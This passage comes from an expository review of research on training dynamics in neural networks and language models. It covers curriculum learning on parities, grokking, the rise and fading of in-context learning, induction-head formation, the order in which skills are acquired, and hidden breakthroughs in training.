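Medvedev and colleagues argue that the mixture of training examples matters, not their order. Others have found benefits from a *curriculum*, which presents examples in a planned order. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) showed that training on two or more well-chosen kinds of random input greatly reduces the computation needed to learn a parity. But they also found that a curriculum with a bounded number of such kinds doesn't help with another class of functions, which they call Hamming mixtures.

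Order seems to matter mainly when easy examples are rare. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) considers data in which a small share of the examples have mostly +1s. If the network sees these easy examples first, it can learn a parity with a fixed number of relevant bits in about *N* steps, up to logarithmic factors. If they make up less than about one in *N*⁴ of the data and appear in random order, a network of similar size needs at least about *N*² steps, because the easy examples hardly affect the average gradient. This lower bound applies to parities of six or more bits and to training with noisy gradients.

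In their experiments, the target was the parity of 5 bits out of 100. When the easy examples came first, the number of training steps needed was the same however rare those examples were in the full data, whereas in random order it increased as they became rarer. But when half of the data were easy, putting the easy examples first made learning slower.

Ordinary human writing probably contains many of these aids. Textbooks print worked solutions, people write about small sums more often than large ones, and short inferences are more common than long ones. Training on such text rewards partial reasoning, while training on a parity problem doesn't. This favours the reply to the argument that general structure is learned late and abruptly.

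However, writers often leave out steps they expect readers to work out, and they phrase the same step in many ways. Kim and Suzuki, by contrast, gave their network every intermediate result, correctly and always in the same position. The experiments show that data can close a large gap, but they don't show that ordinary text closes all the gaps on the way to general reasoning.

### When useful parts are not enough

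A network may find all the relevant parts and still have difficulty combining them. Abbe and colleagues give an example in their paper on leaps. The target is the sum of a separate term for each relevant input and a product of many of those inputs. Its leap is 1, because the separate terms are enough to identify all the relevant inputs and the product adds no new ones. But the network still has to learn the product, which they warn may be hard if it has many factors. Their estimate of the training time doesn't cover such a case, because it assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as the total number of inputs grows.

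In the experiments with intermediate steps, the extra rewards made the ability appear much earlier, but it still appeared suddenly. In the version with teacher forcing, the average loss over all the steps fell steadily, but the loss on the final answer dropped only once the earlier steps were almost perfect. This is because a single mistake in computing parity can make the final answer wrong, even if every other step is right.

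Easy examples sometimes help with only one part of a task. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi tried their curriculum on a target that combined a product of five inputs with a product of six others. The curriculum helped the network learn the first product but not the second. On another target, the sum of *x*₁*x*₂ and the product of the first six inputs, it made hardly any difference. They concluded that the method mostly helps with the shortest term.

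A part that is useful alone may also develop in a form that doesn't suit the whole. The exception to the staircase result is an example:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₄

Each term brings in at most one new input, so the target has the merged-staircase property. But *x*₁ and *x*₂ have identical roles, and so do *x*₃ and *x*₄. Training therefore treats the two members of each pair the same way in the idealised network that Abbe and colleagues analysed in 2022. The network learns to use all four inputs but can't learn whether *x*₃ belongs with *x*₁ or *x*₂. At best, it gives half the weight to each combination, which leaves at least a quarter of the variation in the answer unexplained.

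A slight change to the weights of the terms will almost always break this tie, and real tasks are unlikely to be so exactly balanced. A more likely difficulty is that a component's separate use favours a shortcut. For example, a model might learn to answer common sums such as 25 + 25 by recalling them whole. This lowers the loss but doesn't help with long addition, which requires adding one column at a time and carrying digits. In the product model, the extra rewards shorten the wait only because they push each component towards the form that the complete ability needs.

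## In small experiments, does the general solution come before the specialised one?

In small networks, a general solution can come before or after a specialised one, and changing the data can reverse the order. A solution counts as general here if it works on new problems of one kind, such as fitting a line to points, so even the most general solution in these experiments is far narrower than a general reasoning algorithm.

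### A hard component shared by six tasks

Kim and colleagues' networks stayed on long plateaus when they trained on one task. The researchers also tested what happens when several tasks share a hard component. Each training sequence of 120 inputs and outputs again followed a new hidden function, so the network couldn't memorise answers and had to learn to work out the function from the examples.

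The functions came from six families. Four were numerical: a linear rule, a linear rule that used only three of the ten inputs, a quadratic rule, and a linear rule with a bend in it. The other two were parities of two or three hidden inputs. Kim and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each combination of these families and repeated each training run three times. Every training step used 64 sequences, so when all six families were included, each supplied only about 11.

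The table gives the average number of steps, in thousands, before a network left its plateau. The number in brackets is when it finished learning the task.

| Tasks trained together | Linear rule | Quadratic rule | Parity of two inputs | Parity of three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6 (41.1) | 17.1 (19.2) | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 2 | 13.8 (15.8) | 9.9 (12.1) | 26.5 (43.9) | 60.3 (82.6) |
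| 3 | 4.8 (5.8) | 5.1 (7.2) | 6.6 (7.1) | 9.6 (14.9) |
| 6 | 1.9 (2.4) | 2.4 (4.8) | 2.3 (3.0) | 3.2 (5.0) |

When the network trained on all six tasks, it left the plateau on the linear rule 19 times sooner than when it trained on that rule alone. By then it had seen about 20,000 sequences with a linear rule, compared with 2.3 million in single-task training. For parity of two inputs, the time fell from more than a million steps to 2,300.

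Adding up the tasks' signals doesn't explain this. A component that all six tasks need gets 64 sequences per step whether there is one task or six. Nor did the easiest task just speed up the others. The linear rule with a bend was the fastest task to learn alone, and it took 9,700 steps to leave its plateau. In the six-task mixture, every task left its plateau in a third of that time or less.

Kim and colleagues suggest that seeing the same component in different combinations makes it easier to find. They reproduced the effect in a two-layer network whose outputs all depended on the same hidden features. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs combined those features in different ways than when they combined them in similar ways.

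### What the six tasks share

To test whether the shared component was causing the delay, Kim and colleagues trained a network on one task, saved it as it left the plateau, and trained the saved network on another task. Its plateau on the second task was shorter than a new network's. So the network had already learned from the first task most of what it needed to leave the plateau on the second.

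It isn't clear what the component is. An induction head is an obvious candidate, but the plateaus on the other tasks hardly shortened when the researchers trained networks first on a look-up task that an induction head solves.

During the plateau, a network that trained on a mixture of tasks used the examples to recognise which *family* the function belonged to, but could not yet use them to identify the particular function. It gave the best answer for the family as a whole, which for parity of two inputs is right about 55 per cent of the time. For example, if five of the ten inputs are yes and five are no, 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain exactly one yes, so "odd" is the better guess.

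The same thing happened in a word task, where the network had to work out from five examples which of four words to pick. Trained on this task alone, the network stayed on a plateau for more than 180,000 steps. When the researchers mixed in an easier version with two words, the plateau lasted 3,200 steps.

Training on two tasks together doesn't always help both. In Regbench, a network has to continue strings of symbols produced by a random set of rules. Adding Regbench to the quadratic task shortened the plateau on the quadratic task but not on Regbench. Perhaps Regbench requires another slow component that the network doesn't learn from the quadratic task. Regbench also had its own input layer because its symbols come in a different format. At least in this case, then, one task could help another without the two sharing an input format from the start.

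These results support the argument for early learning more than the argument for gradual learning. A component can be learned far sooner because many tasks share it, even when no task gets extra data. But it is still learned rapidly after a plateau. On the linear rule, the time from the end of the plateau to the end of learning was 15 per cent of the plateau's length with one task and 26 per cent with six. The quadratic rule is a partial exception, because with six tasks the two periods were equally long.

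The wait before the drop shrank more than the drop itself. In the product model, this happens when the parts of an ability are rewarded separately, not when the complete ability is rewarded more.

### When memorising comes first

The functions in these experiments were always new, so the only alternative to the general method was a poor guess. If a network trains repeatedly on a limited set of examples, it can also memorise them.

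In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. One was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so it had to learn from the table how the numbers relate to each other. The network trained on half of the table and was tested on the rest.

The network answered almost all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half of the table until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect there. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation *grokking*, and Pope and Shah were trying to explain it.

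*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network during the delay. The transformer in the study learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the possible sums, about 3,800 examples. Its final algorithm turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, as if moving the hand of a clock. It does this at five frequencies, and the correct answer is the one that matches the result at all five.

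Knowing the algorithm allowed them to track it during training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how much this hurt its answers on the training sums. They also measured how well the network did with *only* those frequencies. Training fell into three stages, measured in passes through the data:

1. **Memorising (0 to 1,400).** The training loss falls, but the network doesn't use the five frequencies.
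2. **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** The network relies more and more on the general algorithm, while the losses on the training and test sums both stay flat.
3. **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The network loses its memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly drops.

The general algorithm grew gradually for 8,000 passes before performance on new sums improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three overlapping stages in networks that learned other operations of this kind, and it explains why the improvement comes so late. To do well on new questions, a network needs the general solution and also has to stop using the memorised one, which gives wrong answers to those questions.

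The networks moved from memorising to the general algorithm mostly because of *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Little loss remains after memorising, as Shah pointed out, but the general algorithm gives the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a method that discourages needlessly complex solutions). However, Power and colleagues' division network eventually generalised without weight decay. They found that noise in training also helps networks generalise, which may explain this result.

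Grokking is weaker evidence for late general learning than it first appears, because the long delay depends on a shortage of training examples. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, near the smallest amount of data that worked, removing 1 per cent of the training data increased the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing 5 per cent would make generalising take five to eight times as long. The time to memorise hardly changed.

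With enough data, Nanda and colleagues found no gap between the training and test losses. Both losses still fell sharply after several passes through the data, so the model learned the general algorithm abruptly even when it didn't memorise the training examples first.

The delay also depends on the network's initial weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They did this by controlling the size of those weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the simpler networks discussed earlier, that size also determines whether training has plateaus.

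### When the general solution comes first

The opposite order appears when networks see a limited set of *tasks* but new examples of each. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues used linear rules, as Kim and colleagues did, but drew them from a fixed list instead of making a new rule for each sequence.

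Suppose you see several receipts from one shop that give the quantities bought and the total, and you want to predict the next total. You could work out the prices from the receipts, a general method that works in any shop. But if you knew that only 50 price lists existed, you could work out which one the shop was using. This specialised method needs fewer receipts, but it fails in a shop with new prices.

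The general method in the experiment is *ridge regression*, a standard way of fitting a line to noisy data. The specialised method compares the examples with every rule on the training list and averages the rules, giving most weight to those that fit best. For any finite list, the specialised method has the lower training loss, so a learner that only minimised final training loss would never settle on the general method.

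Networks often learned the general solution first. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked two-layer transformers as they trained on different numbers of rules. With a few rules, the networks went straight to the specialised solution. With 16 to 128, they first approached the general solution and then left it for the specialised one, so they got better and then worse at new rules. With 362 or more, they reached the general solution and stayed there until training ended.

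The number of rules needed for a lasting general solution varies between networks. In Raventós and colleagues' larger model, it was between 16,384 and 32,768. With more rules than that, training on more examples of the same rules made the network better at new rules, although a solution with a lower training loss existed. With fewer, more training eventually made the network more specialised.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar reversal with images of handwritten characters. The network received eight labelled images and had to label a ninth. During training, each kind of character always had the same label, and three of the eight examples showed the same kind of character as the ninth image. The network could therefore copy the label from the matching examples or recall it from earlier training.

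Singh and colleagues tested which method the model was using by giving it sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works. Performance on this test rose and later fell towards chance, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments had missed the decline because they stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas most of these ran for 50 million.

Copying was enough to solve every training example, so it is surprising that it faded. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes copying as faster to learn, but training as favouring a strategy that relies on stored labels in the long run. When the image to be labelled also appeared among the examples, training no longer favoured stored labels, and the network kept copying. The two strategies compete during training, but they also help each other.

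### Why the general solution can have the stronger signal

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) connects this order directly to the rule that strong signals are learned first. It studies the fixed-list problem with *kernel regression*, a method that combines a fixed set of features and can't form new circuits. This makes it possible to calculate what the method learns as the amount of data grows.

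The specialised solution can be written as a sum of simple and complicated terms. The simple terms depend on the average and spread of the training rules. The complicated terms capture finer details that distinguish one list of training rules from another. Kernel regression learns the simple terms from less data because they have larger eigenvalues. These eigenvalues play the same role here as the strengths of modes in a linear network.

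With only the simple terms, the method comes close to the general solution. As it adds the complicated terms, its answers start to move towards rules on the list. In this setting, the general solution is an unfinished version of the specialised one, and learning the strongest signal first means learning the general solution first.

As the theory also predicted, transformers took much longer to memorise the lists of rules when Turnbull and Simon removed some of the finer details but kept the number of rules the same. So the number of tasks matters partly because a long list has fewer peculiarities to learn.

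This is the clearest case for the first argument, but it depends on the general method being simple in the relevant sense. When rules are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, their average and spread are enough to derive the best general method. A task that can be solved only by combining several rare components may have no simple approximation of this kind.

### Learning a better general rule abruptly

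A network can also learn a crude general rule early and a better one much later. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities of moving between them.

All the networks soon learned to predict states according to how often they had appeared in the sequence. This rule works on any chain, but poorly. A better rule uses what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which requires an induction head. A network could also memorise the training chains and identify which one produced the sequence.

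Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went from the crude general rule to memorising, while those trained on more switched abruptly to the better general rule. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with up to about 7,000 chains, a network that has learned the better rule will later switch to memorising.

At the lower boundary, the two solutions competed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the networks' random starting weights. Some networks formed the induction head fairly early, while others never did. Once one solution predicts slightly better, the network relies on it more, and the other gets less of the training signal.

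They tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network could learn each competing solution. When they slowed the learning of the induction head, the network needed about twice as many chains before it learned the general rule. When they made memorising easier by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, it needed about ten times as many. The network could have learned the better general rule in every case, but it did so only when it could learn that rule before memorising the chains.

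Gibson and colleagues also explain why the induction head forms so abruptly. They simplified the network to a version in which two numbers matter, one for each of the head's two steps. A rough calculation gives the same result as the two-part product model, in which neither number is useful without the other. A more exact calculation shows that training pushes each number very weakly, even without the other. For example, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps a little.

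These small pushes move both numbers steadily in the right direction while the loss barely changes. Once the numbers are large enough, the loss drops sharply. When the researchers altered the data to remove the push on the first step, that step started to develop more slowly, as they had predicted. That push comes from a way of making predictions that the finished induction head doesn't use, so a component can begin to form because of a minor benefit unrelated to its eventual function.

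### What decides the order

The experiments differ most clearly in what the training data repeat.

| Experiment | What repeats | Learned first | Learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six families of functions (Kim and colleagues) | Nothing | Best answer for the whole family | General method |
| Addition modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | Individual sums | Memorised answers | General algorithm |
| 16 to 128 linear rules (Carroll and colleagues) | Rules, but not examples | General method | Method fitted to those rules |
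| 362 or more linear rules (Carroll and colleagues) | Rules, but not examples | General method | No change by the end of training |
| Labelling characters (Singh and colleagues) | Images and their labels | Copying labels from the examples | Recalling stored labels |

More variety usually favours the general solution. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of kinds of character made copying stronger and slower to fade. But adding more images of each kind, beyond a certain point, made copying weaker and faster to fade. With a moderately uneven mixture of common and rare characters, copying appeared later and faded later. With a very uneven mixture, the network never learned to copy.

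Weight decay and similar penalties also tend to help the general solution, whichever solution comes first. They drive the change from memorising to generalising in grokking, and they may prevent copying from fading in Singh and colleagues' networks. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay reduced the number of rules needed for a lasting general solution, though the network also performed worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Varma and colleagues explained grokking by how efficiently each circuit works under weight decay. They used this explanation to correctly predict *ungrokking*, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data.

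We can't judge how hard a solution is to reach from how complex it is once finished. A general method for linear rules stays the same size however many rules there are, while the specialised method has to store every rule, and networks reach the general method first. The algorithm for modular addition is also more compact than a memorised table, but networks memorise first because they can store individual answers long before they have built the circuit for adding angles.

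### Predicting when a network will specialise

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the competition between simplicity and accuracy into a formula. It gives the odds that a network behaves like the specialised solution instead of the general one:

log odds = *γN*^(1 − *α*) × Δ*L* − *C*

Here *N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the specialised solution's loss is on the training tasks. *C* measures how much more complex the specialised solution is, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to carry out each solution. Early in training *C* dominates, so the network prefers the general solution. The other term grows as training continues, and the network switches when the two are equal, at

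*N* = (*C* ÷ *γ*Δ*L*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *α*)).

Adding tasks delays the switch in two ways. The specialised solution has more to store, which raises *C*, and it gains less over the general one, which lowers Δ*L*. If *α* were 0.5, doubling *C* would make the time before the switch four times as long, and also halving Δ*L* would make it 16 times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear rules, on a labelling task and on guessing the mixture of balls in an urn. In each setting, they fitted only *α*, *γ* and a third number used to calculate *C*. For linear rules, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions on average, including in conditions they hadn't used for fitting. As the formula predicts, the time before a network specialised grew more than in proportion to the number of tasks.

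Raventós and colleagues had found that the time increased much more slowly, roughly doubling when there were four times as many rules. But they measured when a network came closest to the general solution, not when it was halfway to the specialised one. A network can start moving away from the general solution fairly early and still take very long to specialise.

Researchers disagree about whether any general solution is permanent. Raventós and colleagues trained networks four times as long and still saw no shift towards specialisation above their threshold, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards it even with many tasks. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar trade-off between loss and complexity, which also implies that the specialised solution should always replace the general one eventually. They don't know why it didn't. The simplest version of their trade-off also doesn't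 cover grokking, because the network moves to a less complex solution when it groks.

Larger networks may specialise more readily. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider networks memorised more and behaved as if complexity were penalised less. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small network raised the number of rules it needed to stay general, but widening a network that was already larger made no difference.

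The formula predicts which solution the network will use, given that both are available from early in training. It therefore doesn't predict how long a network needs to build a general solution. Building that solution took up most of the wait in Kim and colleagues' single-task experiments and in the jump to an induction head.

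## In what order, and how smoothly, do language models acquire general skills?

Openly available language models acquire simple skills in much the same order, starting with copying and ending with multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. Their loss falls smoothly during training, but a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes. Large models can also stop using a general method they have learned and later start using it again.

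### A similar order in different models

The best evidence on order comes from *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026). The researchers assembled 91 short tests, 53 of a single skill and 38 that chain several together. In one test, for example, the model must give the "-ing" form of "run", and in a chained version it must give that form in capital letters. The researchers tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 stages of training each. They counted a skill as acquired at the first stage where a model got more than 80 per cent of the answers right.

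They then compared the order in which skills appeared in each pair of models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and never fell below 0.64. The correlation was 0.87 even between a model whose training data centred on code and one whose data centred on ordinary language.

Language models learn to copy first. They then learn to perform simple operations on letters, such as capitalising, to find a fact in a passage, and to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Basic logic and knowledge such as capital cities come later, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning come last.

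This order gives some support to both sides of the disagreement. Copying works on any text, so a very general skill does appear first. But the tests closest to reasoning come last, even though multistep reasoning is useful on many subjects. We can't tell from the order alone whether reasoning came late because its signal was weak until the model had learned the component skills, or because the training text seldom required it.

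The researchers also checked whether chained tasks appear after the skills they combine. In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task emerged no earlier than either component skill. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 it emerged before both. Those 3 cases all involve finding a first letter, and they may result from how the skills were tested. The researchers' example of the single-skill test asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the chained tests use single words.

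Models usually pass tests of individual skills before tests that chain them, but this order is weak evidence of how they learn the chained skill. A model can't reliably turn "hello" into "BONJOUR" unless it can translate "hello", so it could hardly pass the chained test first, whether it built the chained skill gradually out of its parts or acquired it suddenly long afterwards.

Another of the study's results is more informative about combining skills. The researchers used accuracy curves from other tasks to predict the curve for a chained task, giving most weight to tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. When they used both single-skill and chained tasks, the predictions were off by about 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With single-skill tasks alone, the error rose to about 0.24, although the shape of the predicted curves was nearly as accurate. Chained tasks may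 therefore share a requirement that their components lack, such as the ability to carry out one step after another. Alternatively, chained tasks may simply be harder, so predictions from easier tasks come out too high.

### How much the agreement depends on the pass mark

The order is consistent across models only when acquiring a skill means reaching the same pass mark for every model. When the researchers instead counted a skill as acquired once a model reached half, or 80 per cent, of its own best score on the test, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. They think this relative measure is misleading, because a weak model whose best score is 10 per cent would count as having acquired the skill at 8 per cent.

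With a fixed pass mark, skills that a model never acquires tie for last place, so some of the agreement between models comes from failing the same tasks rather than from learning tasks in the same order.

Some of the tests are also short enough to pass by guessing. The three basic logic tests have 12 questions each, and a model that guessed between true and false would get at least 10 right about 2 per cent of the time. Over 20 stages, its chance of passing at least once could be nearly a third. But luck doesn't explain the overall agreement, since the average correlation was still 0.79 when the researchers required a model to pass at three stages in a row.

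The study covers only about 20 stages per model, so consecutive stages are billions of tokens apart. An induction head could form entirely between two of them. The study can therefore show that copying comes well before arithmetic, but not how long either took to develop.

### Does learning logic first change the order?

If some skills come late because they need a component that ordinary text teaches slowly, teaching that component first should make those skills appear earlier. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tried something close to this in *Logic Before Language*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal proofs before it saw any ordinary text. The model received a set of premises, the steps so far and the goal, and had to produce the next step. For example, given "P implies Q" and "P", it had to conclude "Q".

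The proofs used 247 rules of inference. Cheng and colleagues renamed the symbols at random so that the model couldn't rely on particular letters. They then discarded the parts of the model that represent individual symbols, kept the rest, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

They tested it on 17 of the single-skill and chained tasks from the study of order. It reached an average accuracy of 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random weights, and it finished at 87 per cent, compared with 77 for the other model. The exact saving is uncertain because the other model finished below 80 per cent.

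Practice with symbols in general doesn't seem to explain the gain. A model that started with nested brackets finished at 80 per cent, and one that started with tasks such as sorting finished at 77. But Cheng and colleagues completed only one full training run of each kind, so chance could explain some of these differences.

The improvement barely showed in the average loss. Starting with either proofs or brackets lowered the model's final perplexity by only 1 per cent. This fits the idea that a structure can help with many tasks even though training on ordinary text only weakly favours learning it.

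The experiment doesn't settle whether the order of skills changed, because its main results concern speed and final accuracy. The advantage over the next-best model was clearest on word forms, reading comprehension and chained tasks, at 5.5 to 6.7 percentage points. Such uneven gains could move some skills ahead of others, but a single run with a small model is weak evidence for a new order. The experiment does show that the order isn't built into the network, since a model that trains on proofs first practises abstract rules before it can learn how common words are.

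### A general mechanism that arrives early and abruptly

Induction heads form early but abruptly, as described earlier, although they help with repeated sequences in any kind of text.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. This measure jumped as induction heads formed, and the improvement was large enough to leave a visible bump in the training loss. When the researchers changed the models' design in a way that shifted when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

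For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning is mainly correlational. Aoyama and colleagues note that other researchers attribute learning from worked examples to a different kind of head. So it is safer to say that a widely useful copying mechanism arrives abruptly than that all in-context learning does.

The formula that Aoyama and colleagues used to predict when the heads begin to form is

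tokens seen ≈ 570,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

Here *B* is the number of passages in each training step and *C* is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With 512 passages per step, it gives about 410 million tokens but only 780 steps. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986.

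The researchers then changed how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, the pattern that makes an induction head useful. More repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started, and made them stronger in the end. It did not clearly make them start earlier, although the experiment was too small to rule this out. When only 30 per cent of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

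The product model doesn't quite fit Aoyama and colleagues' result. In the model, a larger reward shortens the wait and the rise by the same factor, but in their experiment the reward mainly affected the rise. So making the relevant pattern more common may not make a mechanism start to develop much earlier, even if the mechanism helps throughout the training text.

### How separate jumps add up to a smooth curve

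Learning a skill usually doesn't visibly change the loss, even if the model learns it as abruptly as it forms induction heads. Michaud and colleagues explain this by treating the loss as a sum over many separate skills, each of which helps predict only some of the text.

Suppose that a network learns each skill in an instant, but that the wait before it does so is proportionally longer for rarer skills. Suppose also that the text requires the *k*th most common skill 1/*k*² times as often as the most common one. If the network learns the first skill after one unit of time, it learns the second after 4 and the tenth after 100. The table shows how much of the removable loss is left after each skill.

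| Skills learned | Time | Loss remaining | Removed by the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 2 | 4 | 24% | 15% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.006% |

The model learns the hundredth skill as suddenly as the first, but doing so removes only 0.006 per cent of the loss. On a graph of the whole training run, the loss would look like a smooth curve after the first few skills. More generally, if the frequency of the *k*th skill is proportional to *k*^−(*α* + 1), the loss remaining after *n* skills is roughly proportional to *n*^−*α*. The table uses *α* = 1.

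By the same calculation, a general reasoning algorithm that removed several per cent of the loss at once would produce a visible step in the loss curve. A smooth curve is therefore evidence against a sudden change of that size, but not against the sudden arrival of an ability that affects few tokens. Difficult reasoning may be such an ability.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed in a real network that sudden drops in the loss on single puzzles can add up to a smooth fall in the overall loss. They trained the network on 500 parity puzzles, some far more common than others, and saw the same pattern as Minniti and colleagues did with 64 puzzles.

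Results on ordinary text are less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, while on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting a token in the larger group requires several skills, each acquired suddenly. But a single skill that improves gradually would produce a similar curve, so these tokens don't distinguish between the two explanations.

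In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five models with 124 million parameters each and saved each one at 222 points during training. They measured the loss on a million tokens that the models had not trained on. The loss on single tokens often fell or rose suddenly, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

These sudden changes were similar in all five models, even though each started with different weights and saw the text in a different order. This suggests that the changes come from the course of learning more than from the text the model has just seen. Chang and colleagues conclude that some abilities can only be learned after others. They also found that models were less likely to "forget" common tokens, meaning that the loss on those tokens was less likely to rise again over the long term.

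### Breakthroughs that the loss on a single token can hide

Even the loss on one token can hide a sudden change if predicting that token depends on several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate the skills by looking at how the model's weights move during training.

Each training step changes all of a network's weights at once. Kangaslahti and colleagues split this change into movements along separate directions, as one might split a walk into northward and eastward parts. For each direction, they estimated how much that movement alone changed the loss on each token. The estimate is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved, with a correction for the loss's curvature. They then grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

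The researchers first tested the method on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Carrying a 1 from one column to the next is a separate skill that can matter for several digits of the answer. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups mostly reflected the digit's position in the answer, and carries made up at most 51 per cent of any group. After they split the loss by direction, carries made up 97 per cent of one group.

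The average loss flattened around step 1,000. After that point, 36 per cent of the groups based on separate directions had their breakthrough, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. A network can therefore still improve at particular skills when its average loss has almost stopped falling.

These figures are better evidence that learning is late than that it is abrupt. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve speeds up most, and every curve has such a point, even a gradual one. The evidence for abrupt changes comes from the shapes of the curves they plot.

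They found similar groups in a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. One group contained cases where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose some of the group descriptions by hand after looking at the examples. Before grouping, they set aside the tokens whose loss rose along the given direction, which were on average more than half of all tokens. The groups therefore show that sudden changes underlie some grammatical skills, but they don't show that most learning works this way.

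A sudden gain along one direction also doesn't have to change the model's abilities suddenly, because movements along other directions may offset it or spread the improvement over time.

### Switching between a general method and a shortcut

These studies all examine when a model acquires a skill. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, instead examined whether a model keeps using a general method once it can. In their tests, a shortcut and the general method lead to different answers.

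In one test, the model receives a series of correctly solved additions and subtractions whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a question whose answer breaks the pattern. If the last answer was 3 and the question is 68 − 60, a model that continues the pattern answers 4, and a model that does the arithmetic answers 8.

Wen and colleagues gave this test to OLMo3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, at many stages of pretraining. It scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. They call this *mode-hopping*.

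They saw the same kind of switching on several other tests.

- **Reversed labels.** The examples label good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". A model has to follow the new rule instead of its usual association.
- **Surprising facts.** The examples are obviously true or false, but the test statements are not. A day on Mercury really does last longer than a year there.
- **Trick questions.** A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10 cents, and the right one is 5 cents.
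- **Hidden identities.** The model reads about 100 unremarkable facts about a historical figure and has to work out who it is, then answer further questions about that person.

On one of the hidden identities, OLMo3 32B named the right person about 90 per cent of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onwards. But its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20 and 95 per cent from one checkpoint to the next. The test had five such questions for each person, so this measure is narrow.

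The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 mostly stayed with the shortcut on some tests, including the bat and ball. The larger version used the general method more often but was liable to drop it. Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from Apertus, another open family, also switched between the two methods.

### Could the jumps be artefacts of the measurement?

Some sudden jumps come from how researchers score a test. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its score goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden gains in ability arise in this way. They said that the probability a model gives to the correct answer improves continuously.

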